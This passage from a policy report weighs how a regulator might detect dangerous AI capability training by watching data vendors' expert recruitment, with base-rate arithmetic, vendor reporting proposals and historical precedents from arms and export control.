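| Share of drives that serve dangerous training | True alarms, one sign | True alarms, two signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 16% |
| 5% | 12% | 50% |
| 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 20% | 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. If half of all sensitive recruitment drives served dangerous training, a single sign would be quite convincing. If only one in a hundred did, five out of six drives that showed both signs would be false alarms.

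The base rate is unknown, and the available clues conflict. One start-up employee thought that orders for training far outnumber orders for testing, but that guess covered every subject. Nearly all the public adverts that mention weapons are for safeguard work, but developers have reason to be more open about that work than about anything else. The base rate also depends on how dangerous training is defined, since including ordinary biology research could mean that a monitor should use a row several places further down the table.

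The second sign helps this much only if it is independent of the first. For example, advertised pay often rises during a burst of adverts, so this sign might appear in 40% of false alarms instead of 10%. The positive predictive value would then be only about 20%.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms would fall most heavily on the developers that do the most safeguard work. Anthropic, with 32 openings for specialists in misuse, could set off many alarms, while a developer with no safeguards team would set off none. If every alarm brought an inquiry or a hostile headline, a company could avoid alarms by hiring fewer testers or by giving its jobs vaguer titles. Vaguer titles would deter suitable candidates and give the monitor less information.

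Experts would also have reasons to stay away. For its biosafety post, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Few people have that experience, and some of them work in government or hope to return to it, where an investigation could seriously damage their careers.

False alarms also take up investigators' time. If a full inquiry occupied two investigators for three weeks, the 65 alarms in the example would take 390 person-weeks, or seven and a half years of work for one person. Nearly seven-eighths of that time would go to false alarms. If the investigators opened an inquiry only after finding the second sign, the inquiries would take about 68 person-weeks, plus the time spent looking for the sign.

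### The China Initiative

A warning system for detecting rare offences among scientists can also cast suspicion on people of one nationality. The US Justice Department announced its China Initiative in November 2018, mainly to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The Daily Northwestern (2025), a student newspaper, cites a *MIT Technology Review* analysis that counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases. By December 2021, about 75% of the cases had not led to a conviction, though some were still open.

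By then, the department had moved from espionage towards "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose links with China. In a November 2020 report, the government conceded that it had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, according to ASBMB, the American biochemists' society. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* lists 24 cases against academics or government scientists, nine of which ended in acquittal or dismissal. One of the nine, against Anming Hu, lasted more than 18 months.

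Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that the guilty verdicts included clear cases of economic espionage and technology theft, as well as what looked like fairly minor administrative breaches. A dismissal doesn't prove that the original suspicion was unreasonable, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence than opening an investigation does. The conviction rate is therefore only a rough guide to how many of the alarms were false.

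*MIT Technology Review* also found that 90% of the cases involved people of Chinese descent, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. Asian American advocates told WORLD that the initiative was deterring academics and young people from becoming US citizens and applying for federal grants. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but deterrence would be especially harmful where developers need a small number of specialists to test their models.

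In February 2022, after a review, the department dropped the name and returned to its original emphasis on espionage and trade secrets. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering education magazine, reports that the initiative had become so controversial that prosecutors in two cases tried to bar any mention of it in court.

Investigations could easily shift from espionage to paperwork violations again. Investigators examining 57 harmless recruitment drives would probably find contractors who had not told their universities about a second job. Those breaches are easier to prove than dangerous training, so an office under pressure to show results might start pursuing them. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that the Justice Department should keep research integrity separate from espionage. A recruitment monitor could do the same by refusing to pass on minor breaches unrelated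 to dangerous capabilities.

Whoever runs the warning system should also publish its mistakes. APA Justice found that the Justice Department had removed at least seven cases that ended in dismissal or acquittal from its online list of China Initiative cases, without explanation. Anyone who later used the list to judge the initiative would have overestimated its accuracy.

Quite apart from discrimination law, nationality would be a particularly poor sign for a recruitment monitor to use, because it is little help in finding out what a developer will do with an expert's work. A contractor often does not know who the client is, and a Chinese virologist's answer is as useful as an American's for training a model or building a filter.

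### Weighing false alarms against a missed warning

Missing a dangerous project could do far more harm than false alarms do. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that he saw a serious risk of a major biological attack within a few years of AI making one widely possible, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

Even if a developer missed a recruitment signal, it might still discover the skill in its own tests or block people who tried to misuse it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The benefit of an early alarm is therefore limited to preventing harm that these later defences would have missed.

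An alarm is worth acting on if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

chance the alarm is true × benefit if true > chance it is false × cost if false

With 8 true alarms and 57 false ones, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a true one is at least seven times the loss from acting on a false one. With the second sign, the benefit only has to be about as large as the loss. With one sign and a base rate of 1%, it would have to be 37 times the loss.

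False alarms can lead to deaths, so even a threat to millions of lives does not justify every response to every alarm. If investigations drive away the people who test models for weapons knowledge, or lead a company to shrink its safeguards team, they make the same catastrophe more likely.

The response therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the alarm. Stopping a training run over a signal that is wrong seven times out of eight would be hard to defend, but a private letter asking the developer why it is recruiting specialists costs very little. Even if a letter prevented harm in only one true case in ten, sending letters would be justified if the benefit in that case were about 70 times the cost of a letter, which is small compared with the harm a weapon could do.

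The regulator can also get the second sign by writing to the developer. It could ask which team ordered the work, whether the material will be used in training, and whether the model will be rewarded for solving the tasks or for refusing them. It could also ask to see the order and the grading rules. Suppose developers can give a satisfactory answer in 90% of false alarms but only 20% of true ones. If the regulator dismissed those cases, it would be left with 6.4 true alarms and 5.7 false ones, so slightly more than half would be true.

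Journalists tried roughly this in 2026. Mashable asked Anthropic about its explosives advert and got a clear answer. Dellinger asked how the conventional weapons job fitted with the company's views on safety and had received no response by publication. A regulator could insist on a reply, but it would still have to judge whether the reply was true. If developers training a dangerous skill could give a convincing false answer in 80% of cases, the regulator would be left with about seven alarms, only 1.6 of them true, and would have wrongly cleared the other 6.4 true ones.

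## Hidden hiring and reporting by data vendors

A developer could hide which specialists it was recruiting with little effort, because data vendors already recruit in ways that leave few public traces, mostly for ordinary business reasons. But vendors also keep detailed records of who ordered the work and who did it, and a government could require them to report some of that information.

### How public traces disappear

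A vendor can make its adverts less informative or stop posting them. Mercor can already recruit biologists without adverts because it has a standing pool of them. The main drawback of a vague job title is that it attracts the wrong people.

Vendors can avoid advertising by recruiting through private referrals. Chinese platforms already pay experts to bring in colleagues. Referral works best in small fields where most specialists know one another, such as research on dangerous pathogens. However, it is slow when a client needs hundreds of people, and it spreads news of the project among the experts best able to judge its purpose.

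A vendor can also recruit under another name. *Feeding the machine*, a feature about the industry, describes Surge recruiting workers through Data Annotation Tech, and an encyclopaedia entry, *Surge AI*, lists two more subsidiaries, Get Hybrid and Task Up. Someone who searched job sites for "Surge" would miss all three. Using other names puts almost no burden on the developer, but it no longer hides the recruitment once a watcher knows them.

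Confidentiality terms mainly protect developers from each other. According to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale after Meta bought a stake in the company, because Meta's rivals feared that their plans and technology would leak. Secrecy probably makes the work somewhat worse, since an expert who doesn't know the purpose of a task has to guess what matters most. It may also deter the experts who worry most about misuse.

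A developer can avoid paying the vendor's margin by hiring the experts itself. A Chinese summary of Mercor's financial documents (茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*) puts the company's gross margin at 33% in the second quarter of 2026. But the developer then has to do the vendor's work, and Dagher cites Epoch AI's finding that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. This is a serious obstacle for a project with a thousand lawyers, but a much smaller one for a project with ten virologists. Hiring directly also raises the risk of a leak, because employees usually know more than contractors about what their work is for.

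Developers could also use foreign vendors. Palazzolo reports that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the trade, increasingly serves Chinese developers. An American developer that ordered from abroad might get worse tasks, since a few American companies have most of the experience in building them, but a foreign vendor could still recruit a handful of good specialists online.

Ready-made datasets may not require any new hiring. According to EconoTimes, Forbes described standard datasets that vendors offer to several buyers. These cost far less than exclusive ones, but competitors can buy them too, and they aren't designed around the weaknesses of one developer's model. Vendors also buy existing material. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor sought start-up founders or technology chiefs who could give it access to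 a large working codebase, for testing models and possibly for training them. A vendor that bought a laboratory's records in the same way would not have to advertise for a virologist.

A developer can do without vendors by training its model on the answers of another developer's model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations use the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train competing ones. This method is less useful for weapons, because the American models should refuse the most dangerous requests. Some of the documents Reuters reviewed were public, so organisations do not always hide such work, even when a foreign government objects to it.

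Direct employment on a small project and shared datasets are probably the cheapest of these methods for a developer, and both can save it money. A monitor therefore could not assume that a developer would find hiding too expensive. It also could not treat a fall in adverts as proof of hiding, since standing pools also reduce adverts.

### What a vendor's records contain

No matter how discreetly a vendor recruits, it has to know which client ordered the work, what the client wants, who is doing the work and how much to pay them.

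| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and invoices | The customer, the price and any exclusive rights | The final user, if a middleman placed the order |
| Specification | The subject, the kind of task and how hard it should be | What the customer will do with the tasks |
| Contractor files | Each expert's qualifications and projects | Why the customer wants that expertise |
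| Finished tasks and rubrics | What a good answer contains | Whether the developer rewards that answer or trains the model to avoid it |
| Payments | How many people worked, and for how long | Work done earlier for a ready-made set |

The specification would usually be the most informative record, since its instructions on difficulty can help to distinguish training from testing. Exclusive rights would be a poor clue, because a developer may pay for them to keep a lead over its competitors or to stop test questions from leaking into anyone's training data.

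Auditors can use payments to check the other records. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子. If it billed a customer $900,000 for a biology project but paid biologists only $100,000, an auditor would want to know where the rest of the work came from. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a ready-made dataset, but the auditor would then know that the customer had bought one.

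An alleged theft from Mercor provides some evidence of what vendors store. On 30 March 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of the company's data. Kannegieter reports that the data allegedly included applicants' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and company secrets. Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to AI services, and said outside investigators were examining the incident.

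Nobody has established publicly how much the hackers took. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the stolen material may have included customers' datasets and information about their secret AI projects. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of it was training data or developers' methods, and how much was information about the experts.

Meta's reaction is better evidence that a vendor's records could reveal more than a list of contractors. It paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the theft might have exposed how AI companies develop their models. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described the breach as having cost Mercor its work for Meta.

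The Mercor breach also shows the risk of giving a government copies of vendors' records. A thief who stole a central register of virology orders would learn what the most advanced models cannot yet do and which scientists know how to teach them. The hackers allegedly offered the Mercor data for $1 million, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. A safer system would leave the tasks and the experts' names with the vendor and collect only a short summary of each order.

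### American vendors and Chinese developers

The trade between American vendors and Chinese developers shows how much hiring can escape public notice. In January 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed Surge was selling RL environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. The wider trade got little attention until 5 August, when Forbes estimated that the largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year buying from American vendors.

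That estimate is rough. Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, explains that Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate figure for RL environments.

The newsletter also reports that one customer, Tencent, had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. OpenAI tracks the last two as dangerous capabilities. Tencent may not have bought the data, and cybersecurity data can be used for defence, but any vendor that read the request learned what Tencent hoped to teach its models before anybody had written the tasks. An early warning system would need this kind of information, which no job advert contained.

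On 11 November, the newsletter ChinaTalk published its own investigation. According to EconoTimes, the investigation linked nine companies to work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence and the type of work varied, so not all nine necessarily sold RL environments. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had bought from Mercor, but it did not identify what Mercor had sold.

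ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. But it did not establish that any of the reported sales covered those subjects, and it cautioned that coding work does not necessarily give a model hacking skills. The investigation is good evidence that a sensitive trade can stay hidden, but it provides none that vendors have sold China a dangerous capability.

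*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that none of the four vendors the New York Post asked in August (Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing) replied. Mercor's chief executive responded in early December, after the founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale, publicly criticised the company. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), on the Russian business site rb.ru, reports that he confirmed Mercor has Chinese customers and said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

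Roko's Basilisk gives a higher share, about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, but the two figures may cover different periods. Even a small share can pay for a lot of training. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, so if at least half of that came in the second quarter, 2% would be $6 million or more. At $2,000 a task, that would buy about 3,000 tasks, more than the 1,928 in Mercor's own training experiment. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

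Politicians have begun to respond. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, told the New York Post that vendors should have to stop working for Chinese companies with military ties if they want American government contracts. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. It says in one of its five findings that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

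However, the report is not mainly about data vendors. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the report's three case studies, which are all American companies that use Chinese models. The committees sort their recommendations under five headings, none of which mentions data vendors: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing the illicit copying of models, and setting durable rules with allies.

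The committees also describe a result that an early warning should anticipate. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) could write complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If American vendors had sold Zhipu exploit-writing tasks, their records would have included those sales months earlier, but nobody has shown that they did.

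Journalists learned about the trade from messages, sales data and people inside the companies. Job adverts could not have revealed it because they seldom name the client. Intelligence agencies may have known more than the public, but a watchdog relying on public evidence would have missed almost all of it.

### Dagher's rule for foreign sales

Dagher's proposal of September 2026 would make vendors responsible for knowing whom they sell to. It builds on the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and some other countries. That programme exempts data that does not relate to an individual, so most AI training data falls outside it. Dagher would close the gap in five steps:

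1. The president declares that supplying AI development services to countries such as China is a national security emergency, and orders the Justice Department to write a new rule.
2. The rule lists the services it covers, from experts' written-out reasoning to RL environments. It applies to data that vendors make to a customer's specification, and leaves out open datasets that anyone can use.
3. A second list names Chinese AI developers to which vendors may not sell at all. Government agencies keep both lists up to date.
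4. For every other buyer, the vendor must find out who really owns the company and what the data will train. A vendor that ignores obvious signs of trouble is liable.
5. People who report violations can claim 10–30% of the resulting penalties under an existing reward scheme, which has a fund of $300 million.

A contractor whose report led to a $10 million penalty could receive $1 million to $3 million, far more than the work pays. Dagher expects rewards to be a strong incentive in an industry where a few firms each employ tens of thousands of contractors. Dagher also thinks know-your-customer checks are practical because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, whereas an AI company may serve millions of people.

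That second argument may not hold for long. Mercor expects that by 2028 it will earn more from start-ups and large ordinary companies than from the makers of foundation models, according to 茄子. Mercor would then have to check many more buyers, some with little public record.

Dagher concedes that some data will still reach China, as smuggled chips do, but argues that raising the cost is better than having no rule. That standard is reasonable for a policy meant to slow a competitor, but a warning system must meet a higher one, because the few orders it misses may be the ones that point to dangerous capabilities.

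### A reporting duty for American orders

Under Dagher's rule, the government would not learn about an American developer's virology tasks, but a domestic rule could reuse parts of it. The list of banned buyers would not apply, since an American developer may lawfully order such tasks. Asking who owns the customer would also matter less, because the ownership of a company like OpenAI is well known. Asking what the data will train would still be useful, and a domestic rule could require vendors to report certain orders based on the answer, within whatever limits the law sets.

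The list of subjects would have to be short. It might include dangerous pathogens, chemical and nuclear weapons, and exploit development, and leave out general biology and programming. The vendor would send a one-page summary within a few days of accepting an order:

| Item | What the vendor reports |
|---|---|
| Customer | Its legal name, and the final user if a middleman is buying |
| Subject | One or more entries from the official list |
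| Size | Number of tasks and number of specialists, without names |
| Stated use | Training, testing, safeguard work, a mixture, or unknown |
| Scoring | Whether the rubric rewards complete answers or refusals |
| Source | New work or a ready-made set |

The last item matters because Dagher's rule focuses on data made to order, and it is unclear how the rule would treat a standard set that a vendor sells privately to several customers. A standard set can teach a model as much as one made to order, so for domestic warning the vendor should report both kinds.

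Dagher would have the Justice Department run the scheme, and Hovde favours the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for monitoring vendors. Neither is ideal for interpreting a virology order. Prosecutors look for offences, and most of these reports would describe lawful work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency within the Commerce Department, would be a better recipient. It already assesses how well AI models can hack, and according to the House committees it judged Zhipu's model the most capable open model at hacking. Its staff could compare an order with the customer's latest test results and call the developer if something looked wrong. They would need a separate agreement on when to involve investigators, because otherwise scientists might treat every report as an accusation.

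The threshold is hard to set because useful projects can be small. Mercor nearly doubled one model's score with 874 tasks, so a threshold of 1,000 would be too high. Suppose a vendor had to report once a customer's orders in one subject reached 200 tasks in a year. At the usual prices, those tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. A $1 million spending threshold would therefore miss projects several times that size.

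A vendor should report when it accepts an order, and again if the customer enlarges the order or changes its stated use. Twenty specialists who each wrote three or four tasks a week would finish 200 in about three weeks. Waiting until delivery to report would delay the warning by that long, which might be most of the lead time on a small project.

Vendors would often have to take the customer's word for how it will use the data. The rule could apply Dagher's standard for obvious signs of trouble. A vendor would be at fault if, for instance, a customer said it was testing refusals but kept asking for longer and more practical solutions. If the customer later trained a model on an ordinary test set, the vendor would not be at fault, because it could not see that happen.

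Without new legislation, agencies could start by requiring vendors that want federal contracts to report sensitive orders, much as McCaul would make ending certain Chinese work a condition of such contracts. The reporting requirement would reach only vendors that value those contracts, and some might value their commercial customers more.

### What the reports would miss

A reporting duty on American vendors would not cover experts whom a developer employs directly or finds through a vendor abroad. It would also miss dangerous skills that a model learns without expert hiring. A developer could stay under the threshold by splitting its orders among vendors. The agency could reduce this problem by requiring every vendor to report small orders once a year.

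Evasion would also make the remaining reports a less reliable sign of dangerous training. The earlier invented example had 200 sensitive recruitment drives in a year, 10 of them for dangerous capability training. If developers running the dangerous drives preferred to hire in secret, vendors might handle 80% of the harmless drives but only 40% of the dangerous ones. They would then report 152 harmless drives and 4 dangerous ones. Only 2.6% of the reports would concern dangerous training, compared with 5% of all the drives, and the agency would never hear about the other 6 dangerous drives.

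Extending the reporting duty to developers would partly fix this. A developer would have to report 200 virology tasks whether it bought them from Mercor, ordered them from Australia or asked its own staff to write them. The vendors' reports would serve as a check, because a developer that left out an order would know the vendor might have reported it. Tasks written in-house would have no such check unless an assessor inside the company could inspect the training data.

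The reporting duty would be most useful against carelessness. Some developers may train a dangerous skill while pursuing something else, such as faster vaccine research, and they have no particular reason to hide the order. If the agency asked them about it, they might test the model earlier or add safeguards. A developer that intends to hide its work could probably avoid being reported, but it would have to stop using the largest vendors or lie to them.

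### Reports from the experts

The experts can also report what they see. A virologist who writes tasks knows whether a client wants a complete laboratory procedure or a set of questions that a model should refuse. Her report would therefore be more informative than any advert, even if she knows the client only by a code name. Experts could also reveal projects run by foreign vendors or by developers themselves, which a reporting duty on American vendors would not cover.

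Contractors often see little of the overall work, though. A project may last only a few days, and a vendor can divide it so that each person sees one small part. Contractors also sign confidentiality agreements and depend on the vendor for their next job, so many would hesitate to speak up even if the law protected them well.

Large projects are more likely to produce a report. Suppose that each expert on a dangerous project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 experts, the chance of at least one report is:

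1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With five experts, it is about 10%. The most secretive projects may rely on a few leading specialists, so this channel could miss them too.

Mistaken reports would be a smaller problem than with adverts if experts could tell dangerous work from harmless work. If each of the 200 drives hired 50 people, and each expert on a harmless project had a 0.1% chance of reporting it by mistake, the agency would hear about six of the 10 dangerous projects and nine of the 190 harmless ones. About 40% of the reported projects would then be dangerous. If experts were often unsure of the work's purpose and the chance of a mistake rose to 1%, the agency would hear about roughly 75 harmless projects, and about 8% of the reported projects would be dangerous.

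Vendors could help by telling experts what the work is for before they accept it. This would also let a virologist turn down a project she considers dangerous without having to report anybody.

The House committee on China, whose *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the November findings, already lists an email address for whistleblowers on its website. But its remit is China, so a biologist worried about an American developer needs another channel. The testing agency could run a confidential form for experts to report the subject, the type of task, how the rubric awards points and roughly how many people are working. The agency should tell experts not to send the tasks themselves, since a collection of weapons questions with expert answers would itself be dangerous.

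Dagher's rewards would fit this channel poorly. They are paid out of penalties, and a lawful order for virology tasks incurs none. A contractor could claim a reward only if a vendor or developer had broken its duty to report. Paying for every tip would encourage people to report harmless projects, and 50 contractors on the same project might all claim payment. For most experts, a prompt answer about whether their concern was justified would probably be a better incentive, and it would teach them what to look for next time.

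## Precedents in arms control and export control

Nobody has yet run a warning system based on experts' AI work, so the closest evidence of how well one might perform comes from past attempts to track people with weapons knowledge. In one case, a physicist detected a secret project three years early using only public journals. In others, officials did not learn which experts had been hired until after they had started work.

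### A gap in the physics journals

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched Western journals for new research on fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a nuclear bomb. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that Germany and the Western Allies were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

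Flyorov was right about the Allies, and his warning came more than three years before the Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945. He had much less reason to worry about Germany. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says that he went there in 1945 on a Soviet mission, which found that the German project had not got very far. The missing papers suggested that secret work was under way, but not how far it had progressed.

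Much of the gap also had an innocent explanation. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of research with even indirect military significance, and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little open research remained. Physicists were also busy with many kinds of war work. The Soviet Union had itself suspended nuclear research in 1941 for that reason, so an American who inferred a bomb project from a similar gap in Soviet journals would have been wrong. The best evidence would have been that papers on fission had disappeared much more completely than papers on other subjects.

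It isn't clear that Flyorov's letter changed anything, or even that Stalin saw it. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet spies had reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after June 1941. A review in *The New York Review of Books* of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb adds that the spies obtained a British government committee's report that a bomb was feasible. But Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the information. Flyorov's observation could have eased that fear, because it was independent of the spies.

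Flyorov's method of watching for scientists who stop publishing would not work for expert contractors. American physicists stopped publishing because they had moved to secret work, but a virologist who spends six hours a week writing tasks for a vendor can keep publishing.

### North Korea's recruiter in Miass

The case most like a data vendor's recruitment drive began in the Russian town of Miass in February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments* describes how Anatoliy Rubtsov began offering missile specialists $1,500 to $4,000 a month to work abroad, including in North Korea. Rubtsov posed as a Russian government official but worked for the North Koreans. At least 60 specialists became involved, and in August ten of them travelled to North Korea to check that the offer was genuine.

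On 15 October, Russian police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport. Most came from the Makeyev design bureau in Miass, which was responsible for Scud and submarine-launched missiles. The authorities stopped a second group in November, bringing the total to 64, and also stopped a separate group of nuclear physicists. The October stop came about eight months after the recruitment began and two months after the first ten specialists had made the trip.

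Russia kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, then let them go home. Its deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, which promised in January 1993 not to employ Russian missile and nuclear experts. But IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials concluded that some of the missile scientists had eventually reached North Korea and given it blueprints and advice. A missile that North Korea tested successfully in June 2016 appears to use the engine and many other features of a Makeyev design.

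The authorities had this warning more than 23 years before the test. They knew the recruiter, the employer and the specialists' names, but still did not keep the knowledge out of North Korea. A Russian defence expert blamed low wages for the attempted departures, and the specialists returned to the same wages.

### Paying the scientists to stay

Western governments tried to address the problem of scientists' wages. In November 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for peaceful research. It began operating in March 1994, two years after Rubtsov started recruiting.

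By the end of 2017, the programme had funded more than 4,200 proposals worth over $1.2 billion, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. More than 76,000 scientists had received grants totalling $569 million, or about $7,500 each. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) counts about 10,000 biologists among the participants up to 2012. The main recipients of American money for biotechnology in Russia were institutes that had belonged to Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

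The centre gave Western governments regular contact with people they worried about and information about their work, though it was not set up as an early warning system. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that scientists submitted detailed work plans and that American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year, partly to make sure that none would support weapons. They rejected a proposed rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. Staff at the centre then monitored the approved projects, and the US Defense Department audited them.

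GAO checked 35 projects and found that the monitoring worked as intended, but it covered only the time the centre paid for. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on American-funded projects, and some spent only a few days. The auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year.

The centre could not reach some scientists at all. Its officials estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet institutes. About 6,500 of them, or 9% to 22%, worked on American-funded projects in 2000. The scientists' own government had to approve proposals, and four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted any. These were probably among the institutes that Western officials most wanted to know about.

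American officials could not independently check whether a participant had worked on weapons, and relied on the scientists' governments to certify it. In a similar programme run by the US Energy Department, GAO examined projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes said the programme's money helped them recruit younger scientists, so it may have increased the number of people with weapons knowledge.

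The contact has also weakened. The ISTC moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan in 2015, and Russia is no longer a member. In January 2026, the United States listed the ISTC's sister centre in Ukraine among the organisations it was leaving (Federal Register, 2026).

### Asking scientists whether they would go

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes and found that about one in five would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, gives the share as 21% and names the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than the others.

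Among scientists who had received Western grants, 12% were willing to go, compared with 25% of those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference is encouraging, but the grants may have gone to scientists who already had better prospects at home or closer ties to the West. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, so scientists it had funded may have given the answer they thought was expected. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many nuclear weapons specialists.

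The survey would have been nearly useless for predicting who would leave. If one in five of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had been willing to consider such a job, that would be 6,000 to 15,000 people. Even if 100 of them had gone, a monitor who treated every willing scientist as a threat would have been wrong more than 98% of the time. Rubtsov's offer was a much better sign because it involved a particular employer, a wage and a list of people.

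### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking operation in which former US intelligence staff worked for the United Arab Emirates. At first, the American contractor CyberPoint employed them under US export licences. Around the start of 2016, the Emirates moved the work to a local company, DarkMatter, and several of the Americans went with it for higher pay. The team used a tool, Karma, that could break into iPhones without the owner clicking anything. Its targets included foreign officials, militants, journalists and human rights activists.

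The public learned about the project in January 2019, when Reuters published an investigation based largely on the account of Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency. A former colleague had recruited her without needing to advertise. On the first day, managers gave new arrivals a cover story that the work was purely defensive, then told them in a second briefing that they would be hacking for the Emirati government. Stroud turned against the project after finding that it was also targeting Americans.

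By then, the FBI had been asking questions for some time, but the hackers had been using their skills for years. The US government had known about the original contract because CyberPoint needed a licence. Officials could tell from the licence which foreign government was buying American help, but not what the team would do after it moved to an Emirati employer.

In September 2021, three of the former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million to settle charges of breaking hacking and export control laws. They also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances. Prosecutors said the men had been told several times that their work counted as a defence service and needed a licence. The settlement came more than five years after they joined DarkMatter.

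Congress then passed a law in March 2022 that generally bars people who leave certain sensitive intelligence posts from security-related work for a foreign government for 30 months. It also requires them to report such work for five years. Such duties are fairly easy to enforce because the agencies already know everyone covered, and those people accepted restrictions when they took the job. Most expert contractors have never held a clearance or made any such agreement with a government.

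### Pilots hired to train Chinese forces

In October 2022, Britain's defence ministry announced that China had recruited former British military pilots to train its armed forces. The BBC's *Ex-UK pilots lured to help Chinese military, MoD says* reports that up to 30 had gone, that head-hunters had offered them large sums, and that Western officials had seen the recruitment increase. An official said the recruitment began before the coronavirus pandemic, according to the New York Times article *China Recruiting Former R.A.F. Pilots*, so the public warning came more than two years after it started.

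The ministry admitted that neither the recruitment nor the training broke any British law at the time. Its main immediate response was a "threat alert", which VOA (2022) called rare, warning pilots that they could be prosecuted for revealing official secrets. Officials could thus detect the recruitment and identify the employer but had no clear power to stop it.

They may also have struggled to say how much harm it had done. The War Zone's *Is China Really Using Ex-UK Military Pilots For Tactics Insights?* notes that some of the pilots had left the forces long before and had served on aircraft that Britain no longer flies. But a pilot doesn't need to know the latest aircraft to explain how Western air forces plan and fight.

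Within days of Britain's announcement, Australia was investigating reports that its own former pilots had been approached, according to a news digest from the Hoover Institution. In June 2023, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, which it accused of using Western instructors to train Chinese military pilots. A year later, the Five Eyes countries issued a joint notice warning that the recruitment was continuing. The notice described well-paid offers that were vague about the final customer.

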